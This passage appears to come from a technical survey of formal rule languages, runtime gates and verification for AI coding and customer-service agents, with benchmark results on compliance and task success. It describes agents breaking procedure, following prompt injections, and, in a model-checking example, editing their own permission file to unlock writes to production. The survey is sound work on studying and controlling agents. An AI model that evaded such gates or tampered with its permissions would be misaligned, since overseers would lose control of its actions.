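R3 requires the agent to revert every temporary change. AgentSpec can trigger a rule when the agent finishes, check whether the debug setting is still on, and use invoke_action to restore the file. The rule thus supplies the missing action, which a refusal could not do. The team must specify this action in advance, which is easy for one known setting but hard for changes that the agent comes up with during the session.

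In Agent-C, R3 is an After rule:

```
After(
  write(path = p, text = x),
  p == "config/debug.yaml" && x != "verbose: false",
  write(path = q, text = y),
  q == p && y == "verbose: false"
)
```

The condition x != "verbose: false" exempts the write that restores the file. Without it, that write would need a restoration of its own, because After requires a strictly later call. Agent-C checks at the end of the session whether any required call is still missing. AgentLTL leaves rules that require a later call out of its gate and scores them on the finished trace, while ContrAgent keeps them pending and reminds the agent.

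According to Xiao and colleagues, a FORGE policy can require that something happened earlier but not that something happen later. Cedar and Dogwood have the same limitation, since they only decide whether to allow a request that has arrived. A team using Dogwood can block a later step until a required action is done, for example by forbidding deployments while a temporary change such as verbose logging is still in place. But an agent that finishes its work without deploying can still leave the logging on.

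### Lists of files

For rules that are only about files, a team may not need a logic. Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, propose "Boundary Contracts", which give files one of four roles for a particular task. Editable files are open to changes, and inspect-only files are there to be read. Required files are ones that the task is expected to involve, and protected files must stay as they are. For the billing bug, the main part of a contract might be:

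```
allowed_edit_paths: [src/billing.py, config/debug.yaml]
must_edit: [tests/test_billing.py]
inspect_only: [src/routes.py]
must_not_edit: [/prod]
```

Eun and colleagues designed these contracts to separate what is relevant to a task from what the agent is permitted to change. An agent may have to read src/routes.py to understand the bug, but that doesn't justify changing the file. It may also have to update a test that the user didn't mention in the request. These are not contracts in the assume-guarantee sense, because they contain no assumption about the environment.

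A second agent writes the contract before the coding agent starts. It uses a prepared knowledge base of files that usually change together and what each recurring type of change, such as adding a field to a response, normally involves. It proposes candidate boundaries in CANDIDATES.yaml. The coding agent chooses the candidate that best fits the request, but still has to work out the fix itself because the contract contains no code.

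The contracts are advisory. The coding agent receives them as part of its instructions, and nothing stops it from editing a protected file. They still seemed to help in a pilot study, where the number of fully acceptable patches rose from 9 to 18 out of 40. Eun and colleagues suggest that repository tools could enforce the roles, for instance by letting the agent read an inspect-only file but rejecting its edits.

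The main advantage of such a list is that a reviewer can read it file by file without learning any notation, and can compare two versions at a glance. Compliance is also simple to check. After the session, software can compare the list with the files that differ from the original. During the session, ordinary file permissions can protect all other files, including from scripts that the agent starts. Like a frame condition, a list of editable files also rules out changes to files that nobody thought to forbid.

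These lists cannot express rules that depend on order or number. They give the same verdict on any two sessions in which the agent reads and changes the same files, so they cannot distinguish an edit before an approval from an edit after it, or five deletions from six when the agent repeatedly deletes the same files. They cannot express R3 either. Marking config/debug.yaml as required does not help, because the agent meets that requirement by turning on verbose logging. Each path also covers a whole file, so a list that lets the agent change one setting in config/debug.yaml lets it change all of them.

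A list can also be wrong. Some of the failures in the pilot occurred because the boundary was too narrow for the task, and Eun and colleagues leave open whether an agent should then be able to change it. If the agent can extend the list on its own, the list hardly limits it. If it has to ask a human first, the team is back to a rule about history:

∀f G(edit(f) → (listed(f) ∨ (true S extend(f))))

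extend(f) is true at the step where a human adds file f to the list. The formula allows an edit to a file that was on the original list or that a human added earlier in the session. A plain list can't express this procedure, but Dogwood or a few lines of Datalog could.

### The languages compared

In the table, "Python" means that the language can express a rule only by calling a function that someone has programmed separately.

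| Language | Form of a rule | What it observes | Access to history | Required actions | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | trigger, check, enforce | actions, state changes, end of task | Python | can run a fixed action at the end | Python | Python |
| Agent-C | Before, After, Seq, Forall, Exists | calls, outputs, tool state before each call | earlier calls, but no "since" | checked at the end | yes | nearly, with a fingerprint of the code |
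| AgentLTL | weighted temporal formulas with variables | calls and results | whole trace | scored after the session | Python | yes, with Python predicates for single steps |
| ContrAgent | assumption and guarantee in LTLf | calls, results, model's text, permissions | whole trace, counters | pending, with a reminder | yes | yes |
| Oroboro | patterns of events | Python state at each sampling event | fixed number of events, or Python | only within a fixed number of events | Python | up to a fixed distance, or Python |
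| Datalog (PCAS, FORGE) | "if" rules over facts | recorded facts about one or more agents | past conditions | none in FORGE | yes, given facts about paths | yes, given step numbers |
| Cedar | permit, forbid | one request | none | none | yes | no |
| Dogwood | Cedar with temporal conditions | requests, responses, errors | one session, up to 24 hours | none | yes | yes, but approvals expire |
| Boundary Contracts | roles for files | files read and edited | no order or counts | files that the task must involve | yes, as advice | no |

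## What can be proved before the agent runs?

Teams mainly use the languages compared above to check an agent during or after a session. Before the first session, they can also try to prove properties of the program around the model, a plan the agent proposes, the rules, or the gate. The proof about the gate is the shortest and covers the most, because it holds whatever the model does.

### A program whose model may choose anything

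Model checking is an automatic way to prove that a program keeps a rule in every possible run. One describes the program as a set of states, with the moves available and the predicates true in each. Software then follows every move from the starting state until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state that breaks the rule, it returns the path to that state as a counterexample. Otherwise, the rule holds in runs of any length, since a longer run can only revisit states the software has already examined.

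A coding agent is hard to verify before it runs because nobody can specify which call its language model will make in each state. The usual solution is to assume that the model may make any call in any state.

Suppose the agent's program enforces R1 with a permission list that denies writes under /prod. The list is in a repository file that the program reloads after every test run. The table leaves out calls that change the file back.

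| State | Model's choice | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| **locked:** the list in force denies /prod | allow /prod in the permission file | pending |
| | any other call | locked |
| **pending:** the file allows /prod, but the old list is still in force | run the tests | open |
| | any other call | pending |
| **open:** the list in force allows /prod | write under /prod | production written |
| | any other call | open |

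R1 becomes AG ¬write_prod, where A means "on every path". The predicate write_prod is true only in the state "production written". Starting from "locked", the search reaches "pending", then "open", then "production written", and returns this counterexample:

locked → pending → open → production written

In this counterexample, the agent edits the permission file, runs the tests and then writes to production. The program permits this path, though the model might never take it. If the program loads the list only once, at the start, running the tests no longer leads from "pending" to "open". The search then finds two states and stops, which proves that R1 holds for this description of the program, even if the model tries to break the rule.

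A model treated as an unrestricted chooser can break any rule that the surrounding program doesn't enforce. Without a check on deployments, for example, the model can deploy on its first call and break R2. R3 fails in an ordinary program too, because the model can turn on verbose logging and end the session without restoring the file. R3 can be proved only if the program itself restores the file before it lets the session end.

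In the early 2000s, long before language models could act as agents, Rafael Bordini, Michael Fisher and others model checked agents written in AgentSpeak, a language for belief-desire-intention agents. Such an agent has explicit beliefs and goals and, unlike a language model, a library of plans with conditions for their use. A model checker can therefore follow how the program arrives at each choice. It can also check rules about the agent's reasons, such as never deploying unless the agent believes that a human has approved.

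AgentVerify is a recent system that uses the unrestricted chooser. According to Dantas and colleagues, it treats the model as a nondeterministic part of a finite-state machine and has temporal rules for memory, tool protocols and human approval. They rate the study at high risk of bias, a category they use for early work with weaknesses such as thin evaluations.

The check can also include the actual language model. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tool that turns each state into a prompt, prompts the model for an action and follows only that action. Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems, then checks the resulting states. This avoids counterexamples that rely on actions the model would never take. But the result holds only for that model, that prompt and fixed random seeds, and only if the model's action depends on the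 current state alone. A coding agent's actions depend on the whole conversation, so nearly every step of every session would be a new state.

Even with an unrestricted chooser, the number of states can grow quickly. Recording whether each of 20 files has changed gives 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Including only the facts that the rule depends on, as the table above does, helps limit this growth. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and that none of the studies they reviewed applied model checking to realistic long tasks, which may involve hundreds of actions.

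### Fixed workflows

Some teams restrict the model's choices by using a graph to fix the possible orders of steps. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a human review, and each edge leads to a permitted next step. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts such graphs automatically from four agent frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI.

To check a temporal rule, the software searches pairs of a workflow node and a state of the rule's automaton. The node shows where the agent is in the workflow, and the state records which earlier events matter to the rule. With 12 nodes and a two-state automaton there are at most 24 pairs, so the search is fast. If the search reaches a violation, the software returns the path to it as a "witness".

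Agentproof can also check that every path to a sensitive tool passes through a human step. This check is weaker than R2 because it accepts the workflow "ask human, edit, deploy", where the edit comes after the review. The rule language doesn't help much because it has no past operators. Its example of a deployment rule, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, requires an approval *after* a deployment, so an agent could deploy without prior approval.

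Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate defects. Five had structural defects, such as a step with no way forward, and ten had no human step. These numbers don't show how common such defects are in practice. More usefully, the search found a missing review after an email draft, a defect that ten random runs of that workflow had not revealed. The search can raise false alarms because it assumes the agent can take every conditional edge. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often false alarms occur.

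This kind of check is of little use for a free-ranging coding agent, whose graph is a single model node with edges to every tool and back. Every order of calls is a possible path, so the check would report violations of R1, R2 and R4 for any such agent unless the graph also included the gate.

### A single plan

An agent can also write out a plan before it acts, and software can check the plan first. If the plan is a plain list of calls, this is no harder than checking a recorded trace. But most useful plans have branches, because the agent doesn't yet know what the tools will return. For example:

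1. Fix src/billing.py.
2. Ask a human to approve the release, and stop if the answer is no.
3. Deploy, then run a smoke test.
4. If the smoke test fails, correct the code and deploy again.

If the smoke test passes, this plan satisfies R2. If it fails, the agent edits the code after the approval and deploys it without a new one. A model checker follows both branches and finds this violation before the agent runs. Returning to step 2 after each correction fixes the plan.

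*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) automates this for plans in plain language. A language model translates the plan into a state machine and the requirements into temporal logic, and the model checker NuSMV checks the state machine against the requirements. Dantas and colleagues report that, with GPT-5 as the translator, the method classified plans from the PlanBench benchmark with an F1 score of 96.3% (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms). They add that nobody verified whether the state machines had the same meaning as the plans. If the translator leaves out the failed smoke test, NuSMV will prove that the state machine satisfies R2, even though the original plan may not.

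A proof about a plan is also useful only while the agent follows that plan. An agent that finds an unexpected bug halfway through may have to change the plan, and the new version needs its own proof. A gate can stop the agent if it departs from the approved plan, but the team then also depends on the gate working correctly.

### Policy code with a proof

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, apply verification to the code that decides whether a call may run. A language model turns a request in plain language into a Python function and a set of conditions that the function must meet. The system then looks for ambiguities in the request, generates and runs tests, and passes the code to Nagini, a program verifier for Python. Nagini tries to prove a statement of the form

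{precondition} function {postcondition}

meaning that if the precondition is true when the function starts, the postcondition is true when it finishes. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the language model, which revises its work. The loop ends when the proof succeeds or after a fixed number of attempts.

Suppose the model writes this function for R2, where each argument is the number of a step and 0 means "never":

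```
def may_deploy(last_edit, last_approval):
    return last_approval >= last_edit
```

The precondition is that neither number is negative. The postcondition is that the function returns "true" only if last_approval is greater than last_edit. The proof fails because both numbers may be 0, and the function then allows the deployment although nobody has approved anything. Tests that always start with an edit would miss this mistake, because an edit and an approval never happen at the same step. Replacing >= with > corrects the function, and the proof then succeeds.

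In VeriGuard's experiments, another language model reads the agent's input and output during the session and supplies the two numbers as the function's arguments. The proof does not cover this step. If that model mistakes "not approved" for an approval, the verified function will allow the deployment. A language model also generates the conditions, and Miculicich and colleagues state that the user must check them by hand for the proof to have its intended meaning.

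VeriGuard stopped every attack in Agent Security Bench, a test of prompt injection and similar attacks, with each of four models, but so did a simpler guard that just asked a language model whether each action complied. VeriGuard interfered less with ordinary work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 63.3% of tasks under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the simpler guard. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, no attacks succeeded even before they added formal verification. The benchmark therefore gives no evidence that the proof prevented any attacks. Proof might matter more for rare cases like the two zeros above, which a benchmark can easily miss.

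### A probability instead of a proof

An unrestricted model can always break R3, but a team may still want to know how likely its actual agent is to do so. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates this from recorded sessions. It reduces each situation to a few predicates and counts how often the agent moves from one combination of their values to another. The result is a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on each move. The rule has the form AG ¬unsafe, and the software computes the probability that the agent will stay safe instead of giving a yes or no.

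For R3, suppose the recorded sessions include 100 steps from each of two states:

| Current state | Stays there | Moves to the other state | Ends the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing owed | 70 | 10, by making a temporary change | 20, with R3 satisfied |
| revert owed | 80 | 15, by reverting the change | 5, with R3 broken |

Let p be the probability that the session will eventually break R3 if a revert is owed now, and q the same probability if nothing is owed. Then

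p = 0.80p + 0.15q + 0.05  
q = 0.70q + 0.10p

The solution is p = 1/3 and q = 1/9. The probability of staying safe is about 0.89 at first and falls to 0.67 when the agent turns on verbose logging. A monitor with a threshold of 0.7 would warn the agent at that point. With a threshold of 0.9, it would warn the agent before the agent had done anything.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues found this trade-off in their experiments. In driving simulations, a threshold of 0.3 gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms. A threshold of 0.7 gave up to 38.66 seconds, but at that setting the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. (The driving software was not built on a language model.) The household agent did run on one, GPT-4o mini, and here the threshold was 0.9:

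| Response to a warning | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| no monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| add the warning to the prompt | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| halt the agent | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The method can give a statistical guarantee, for example that its estimate is within 0.1 of the true probability with 95% confidence. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that this would take at least 530 recorded sessions per household task, and up to about 100,000 in some cases. They used 30, so their estimates don't have this guarantee, though their results show that the warnings can be useful. The guarantee also assumes that the agent's next move depends only on the current state. An agent that forgot its temporary changes more often in long sessions would violate this, and more data would not correct the error. A new version of the model may also behave differently, so the team would have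 to collect new sessions after each upgrade.

### Rules that conflict

Some mistakes are in the rules, and a solver can find them without any information about the agent. AWS does this for Cedar with a tool called Cedar Analysis, which turns policies into mathematical formulas. It can then answer questions like these:

- **Can the policy ever apply?** One of AWS's examples permits refunds to customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum. No customer has two tiers, so the policy permits nothing. The author probably meant "or".
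- **Does it permit everything?** Another example allows a discount if the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100.
- **Does another policy cancel it?** A policy that permits Gold customers refunds below $100 has no effect if another forbids them refunds below $500.
- **What does a change do?** Adding a condition to an exception looks stricter, but it makes the exception narrower and can therefore permit more requests.

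When a team attaches policies to its gateway, AWS analyses the whole set together. If it finds an error, the attachment fails and the team gets a description of the problem.

Temporal rules need the same kind of analysis, but over traces instead of single requests. To check whether a rule is redundant, a solver looks for a trace that breaks it but satisfies all the others. If there is none, the team can delete the rule. For example, R2 makes the weaker rule "no deployment before the first approval" redundant, because any trace that breaks the weaker rule also breaks R2.

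Conflicts are harder to define. Suppose someone adds a rule that the agent must deploy every edit immediately:

G(edit → X deploy)

Suppose the agent edits a file at step i. The new rule requires a deployment at step i + 1. R2 then requires ¬edit S approve to be true at step i + 1, which could happen in two ways:

- The approval happens at step i + 1 itself. But that step is the deployment, and each step contains only one call.
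- ¬edit S approve was already true at step i. But step i is an edit, which cancels any earlier approval.

Neither is possible, so an agent that edits anything must break one of the rules. But an agent that never edits satisfies both, so a solver searching only for a trace that satisfies both rules would find one. The team has to add the requirement F edit, meaning the agent edits at least once. It also has to specify that each step contains only one call, or the solver might return a trace in which a single step is both an approval and a deployment.

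Xiao and colleagues test whether all assumptions and guarantees in a library can be true together. If they can't, their software lists every minimal conflicting set, meaning a set that becomes consistent if any one member is removed. In this example the set is R2, the new rule and F edit, so the team knows to look at those rather than R1, R3 or R4. The software doesn't report a conflict if the assumptions alone contradict each other, because those contracts never apply at the same time.

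Without this check, the team would probably discover the conflict during a session. After the first edit, Xiao and colleagues' gate would reject a deployment under R2 and every other call under the new rule, so the agent could do nothing more. A better rule might be G(approve → X deploy), which requires the agent to deploy immediately after each approval and is compatible with R2.

### Why a correct gate is enough

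With a gate, Pnueli's induction over every possible step only needs to consider the steps that the gate lets through. Without one, it would have to cover every step the language model might choose, and nobody can list those.

The theorem is that if every relevant action passes through a correct gate for a safety property, every executed trace satisfies that property, whatever the model does. The proof is by induction on the number of executed actions and uses the monitor's verdict "permanently violated":

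1. **Start.** At least one trace satisfies the rule, and every trace is a continuation of the empty one. The empty trace therefore does not permanently violate the rule.
2. **Step.** Suppose the trace so far does not permanently violate the rule, and the model proposes another call. If the call would cause a permanent violation, the gate refuses it and the trace stays as it was. Otherwise the call runs, and the longer trace does not permanently violate the rule either.
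3. **End.** Suppose the finished trace broke the rule. Because the rule is a safety property, some prefix of the trace would already have violated it permanently. The first two steps rule this out, so the finished trace satisfies the rule.

The proof does not depend on how the model chooses its calls, so it holds even if the model is confused or following an attacker's instructions. A team can also replace the model without repeating the proof.

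A model checker gives the same result for R2. It searches the unrestricted chooser combined with the two-state automaton for R2, which has no move for a deployment in the state "not approved". The search ends after reaching the states "not approved" and "approved", and finds no forbidden deployment.

The theorem depends on these premises:

- **The rule is a safety property that at least one trace satisfies.** R1, R2 and R4 qualify, but R3 does not.
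- **Every action that the rule concerns passes through the gate before it takes effect.** Engineers call this complete mediation.
- **The gate evaluates the predicates correctly, and in time.** For a rule against reading files that contain passwords, the gate may learn what a file contains only after the agent has read it.
- **The monitor recognises each permanent violation at the call that causes it.** Progression with ordinary simplification does this for R1, R2 and R4, but it can be late for other rules.
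- **The gate checks calls one at a time, in the order in which they take effect.** Otherwise two simultaneous deployments might both pass on one single-use approval, as in Dogwood.
- **Nobody can tamper with the gate's rules or its record of the session.** An agent that could mark a deployment as approved would not need a human.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their own system has a similar dependence, because its counters rely on the surrounding software to report events correctly. They leave protecting those reports to others.

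If a team has several safety properties, the proof applies to each separately, even if the rules conflict. The rule that every edit needs an immediate deployment is not a safety property, because a session that stops after an edit breaks the rule but could have satisfied it by continuing. In the conflict above, the gate would therefore still guarantee R2, but the agent would be stuck after its first edit, with either the billing bug unfixed or the fix undeployed.

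## Do enforced rules keep agents compliant, and do the tasks still get done?

A correct gate guarantees R2, but the proof does not cover what an agent does after the gate refuses its deployment. The agent may ask a human, try something else or give up, so researchers have measured compliance and task completion together. Most of their tests simulate customer service, where an agent handles refunds or bookings under a written policy. In some experiments, a gate removed nearly all violations with almost no drop in completed tasks, but in another, agents with a verifier rarely completed more than 5% of their tasks without breaking a rule.

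### A gate compared with a prompt

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent live on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven settings, such as a bank, a hotel and a library. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks per setting and three trials. Each procedure permits some requests and forbids others. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks the agent completes, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that are correctly blocked.

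| Condition | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none (1.96 s in total) |
| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Most of the rise in safety from 32% to 98% doesn't require the gate. The agent in the first row never received the procedure. Most teams would at least put it in the prompt, and that alone brought safety to 94%. The gate's main advantage over the prompt is in success. The prompted agent refused many requests that the procedure allowed, especially when the procedure was long. It completed 87% of permitted tasks when there were one or two constraints, but only 18% when there were ten or more. Under the gate, success stayed at 77% or above and safety at 92% or above, however many constraints there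 were.

The gate also preserved safety better than prompting did when the model was weaker. When Xiao and colleagues switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent's safety fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. Task success under the gate still fell from 90% to 68%. Even the stronger model sometimes gave up after a refusal. In the healthcare setting, this lowered success from 90% to 83%, although the agent was free to retry.

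There are two reasons for caution. SOPBench supplies each procedure as an explicit graph of constraints, and Xiao and colleagues compiled their contracts from it, so they started with much better rules than a team with only a prose policy would have. Even so, when they replayed the contracts over recorded sessions from 23 models, the contracts caught only about 75% of the unsafe sessions. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to gaps in the contracts, since correcting the most influential predicate raised the figure by just 0.3 percentage points. (False alarms were rare, at under 1% of safe sessions for 19 of the 23 models.)

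The other reason is a commercial interest. Two of the paper's three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, a company whose software enforces contracts on agents, and ContrAgent's code grew out of that software.

### Safe success on τ-bench

SOPBench measures success and safety on different tasks, so its figures of 90% and 98% can't be combined into a safe success rate. Kamath and colleagues measured such a rate, which they call "utility", by counting a task only if the agent completes it and follows the policy throughout. They tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. With open-weight models, they also tested AgentSpec and DynaGuard. DynaGuard is a language model that judges whether an agent's output follows a written policy.

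| Agent's model | Tasks | No gate | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 76.5% | not tested | not tested | 80.5% |
| | airline | 42.0% | not tested | not tested | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | retail | 71.0% | not tested | not tested | 73.6% |
| | airline | 38.0% | not tested | not tested | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | retail | 25.5% | 9.6% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
| | airline | 17.3% | 17.0% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
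| Qwen3-8B | retail | 11.3% | 7.2% | 29.4% | 42.1% |
| | airline | 12.0% | 16.8% | 26.7% | 39.3% |

Compliance under Agent-C was 100% for every model, as expected, because the gate enforces the same policy that the scoring uses. Adding Agent-C also raised safe success in every row. Agents may not have completed more tasks in total, though, because safe success also rises when the gate makes an agent follow the rules on a task it would otherwise have completed by breaking them.

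The gain is small for the strongest models. On retail and airline tasks combined, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 66.1% to 69.3%, according to Kamath and colleagues' abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference. Another version of the abstract gives 71.8% and 75.2%, but the results in the table average to the ICLR figures. The gain of 3.2 percentage points is about five tasks out of 165. On airline tasks alone, Sonnet's gain is about as large as the margin of error.

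Weaker models gained much more because they broke the policy far more often. Without a gate, Qwen3-8B followed the policy in 23% of retail sessions, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

AgentSpec's lower scores are weaker evidence against its language than they seem, because its conditions are Python functions and could have enforced the same rules as Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and a more careful set would probably have scored higher. Some of the difference may also come from how each system makes the model retry. With Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, Agent-C's safe success fell from 42.1% to 36.5% when it had to resend the whole prompt after a refusal instead of backtracking.

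DynaGuard did badly on both compliance and task completion. With Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, the agent broke the policy in 23% of sessions despite the judge, and safe success was lower than with no gate. DynaGuard was also the slowest option. With this model, ordinary tasks took an average of 494 seconds under DynaGuard, compared with slightly less under Agent-C and 409 seconds under AgentSpec.

### Tasks that succeed while breaking procedure

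Violations can go undetected when a benchmark measures only outcomes. Xiao and colleagues used their contracts to score 4,464 recorded sessions from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with retail, airline and telecom tasks. They counted a task as reliable only if the agent succeeded on all four attempts. Claude 3.7 was reliable on 59.6% of retail tasks, 36.0% of airline tasks and 25.4% of telecom tasks when judged by outcome alone. When they also required that no attempt break any of 37 policy rules, all three figures fell to zero.

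Most of this comes from the policies' rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which Claude 3.7 broke in 97% to 99% of its successful sessions. Without that rule, the three figures are 59%, 26% and 19%. Almost the whole gap in retail therefore came from a rule about the format of a turn, and few customers would notice when it was broken. Other violations matter more. In 46% of its successful telecom sessions, o4-mini broke a group of rules by acting before looking up the customer's data usage.

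Elkoussy and Perez found a similar gap on their own benchmark, in which agents must call simple arithmetic tools in a prescribed order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall sequence of calls. The order of these calls has no consequences, but for a coding agent bound by R2, the order determines whether a human has seen the code that goes live.

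### Attacks and dangerous commands

Agents also break rules because someone is trying to make them. Kamath and colleagues wrote 34 extra tasks, 17 retail and 17 airline, in which the customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as cancelling another person's order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the harmful thing in 5 retail tasks and 2 airline tasks without a gate, and in none with Agent-C.

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as an email or a search result. Xiao and colleagues tested a contract against such attacks using AgentDojo benchmark recordings of runs by 22 models. The contract blocks a call with side effects if the call's target, such as an email address, came from a tool's output, the user never mentioned it, and the task gives no other reason to use it. Like R2, the contract depends on what happened earlier in the session.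 It cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%.

On GPT-4o, the contract cut successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed one fewer ordinary task. With a trained classifier, only 7.95% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 41.9% of ordinary tasks instead of 72.6%. These comparisons use recordings, so they count every blocked attack as stopped, although a live agent might have tried another route. The contract also needed a list of legitimate targets, which Xiao and colleagues took partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call, for example because the attacker only wanted the agent to say something.

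AgentSpec provides the most relevant attack results for coding agents. Wang and colleagues tested it on RedCode-Exec, a set of prompts that lead agents to run code with 25 types of vulnerability. AgentSpec prevented over 90% of the unsafe executions and added only milliseconds of delay. In other tests, it eliminated every hazardous action in ten categories of household tasks and every traffic violation in the driving scenarios. A gate that refused everything would do at least as well on all these measures, so they can't show whether an agent could still complete its tasks. The τ-bench results above suggest that it often could, at least in customer service.

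### What happens after a violation

The effect of a gate also depends on how it responds to a violation. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on their arithmetic benchmark, running each model 360 times per setting. The settings were a baseline with no gate, block-and-warn, which allows a refused call if the agent repeats it, and soft-block, which ends the run after three violations of a rule. The table gives the average compliance score, where 1 means the agent broke no rules.

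| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models and raised the share of correct answers by 1.9 percentage points on average. The two models that got slightly worse had the highest baseline scores.

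A gate can lower compliance because the score includes rules that require calls as well as rules that forbid them, and an agent whose run ends early never makes the remaining required calls. Elkoussy and Perez write that soft-block was the worst setting for four of the seven models. By their own figures it was the worst for only three, but the drop in compliance was large for Kimi-K2.6.

### Compliance as a training signal

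Elkoussy and Perez also used their compliance score to train a model to propose fewer forbidden calls, whereas a gate leaves the model unchanged. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 300 short exercises. Half of the reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from getting the correct answer and a quarter from similarity to a reference solution.

On procedures with a structure absent from its training data, the model's compliance score rose from 0.628 to 0.803, and its share of correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. It improved by a similar amount when Elkoussy and Perez gave the tools unfamiliar names, so it hadn't just memorised which tool to call. On the full benchmark, its compliance score rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and its average number of tool calls per task fell from 50.5 to 9.1.

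The experiment used one small model. The reward also included correct answers and reference solutions, so the results can't be attributed to the compliance score alone. A compliance of 0.775 is still far too low for a rule like R1, so an agent trained this way would still need a gate, though the training could reduce how often the gate has to refuse a call.

### Advice about which files to edit

The Boundary Contracts pilot is the only one of these experiments on ordinary software maintenance, and it did not enforce any rules. Eun and colleagues gave a Codex-based agent 40 maintenance tasks in one company's repository, which had more than 2,900 Java and XML files. The agent did each task once with only the request and once with a contract that assigned roles to files.

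| Outcome over 40 tasks | Request only | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| strictly acceptable patches | 9 | 18 |
| expected edits that the agent omitted | 62 | 34 |
| unnecessary edits | 56 | 22 |
| blocking defects | 52 | 26 |
| tasks with the required tests | 11 | 26 |

Eun and colleagues checked whether the contracts helped only by telling the agent where to look. In the 21 tasks where the agent edited at least one of the same files under both conditions, unnecessary edits still fell from 29 to 9, and strictly acceptable patches rose from 7 to 11. This is some evidence that the roles helped the agent leave other files alone, although the contracts may still have led it to different additional files.

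Each condition was run only once, so some of the improvement could be chance. Eun and colleagues judged the patches using reviews that a language model drafted and a person corrected, and they did not run the repository's full test suite. Even with a contract, more than half of the patches were not strictly acceptable.

### The verifier tax

The most pessimistic result comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which used the same τ-bench tasks on which Agent-C did well. The study tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, over 2,970 sessions. It compared an ordinary tool-calling agent with two versions that add a planner and a verifier, with the same language model filling every role. One verifier checks each proposal for general mistakes, and the other also checks it against the written policy. The agent can revise a rejected proposal, but after three rejections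 in a row the last proposal goes through anyway.

They report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but the safe success rate exceeded 5% in only one of twelve settings, where it was 5.3%. They call the extra conversation and computation the "verifier tax". Agents with a planner and a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent. Some of that increase comes from planning, and the verifier's share is unknown because no version had a planner without a verifier.

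The 94% probably refers to the chance that the verifier stops a non-compliant proposal. The detailed results define it this way and report 94.1% for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. However, the abstract describes it as a share of non-compliant actions, and the introduction and conclusion describe it as a share of sessions.

It would be natural to conclude that blocking unsafe actions had ruined the agents' work. But the same study's figures without a verifier don't support that:

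| Model | Tasks | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, policy verifier | All successes, no verifier | All successes, policy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| | retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| | retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

Safe success was already close to zero when nothing blocked the agents. The verifier raised it slightly in three of the four cases and barely changed the total number of successes. Nearly every success counted as unsafe with or without a verifier, and this needs explaining.

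### Why the results differ

The study's definition of a violation explains most of this. On retail tasks, the most common violation by far was using an invented identifier. In one session the customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent searched the database for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. Sah and colleagues count such a search as a violation even if the agent goes on to complete the task. But their verifier was instructed to approve searches for a customer's identity, because agents verify customers that way. The verifier therefore approved calls that the audit later marked as unsafe, and the 94% probably leaves most of them out.

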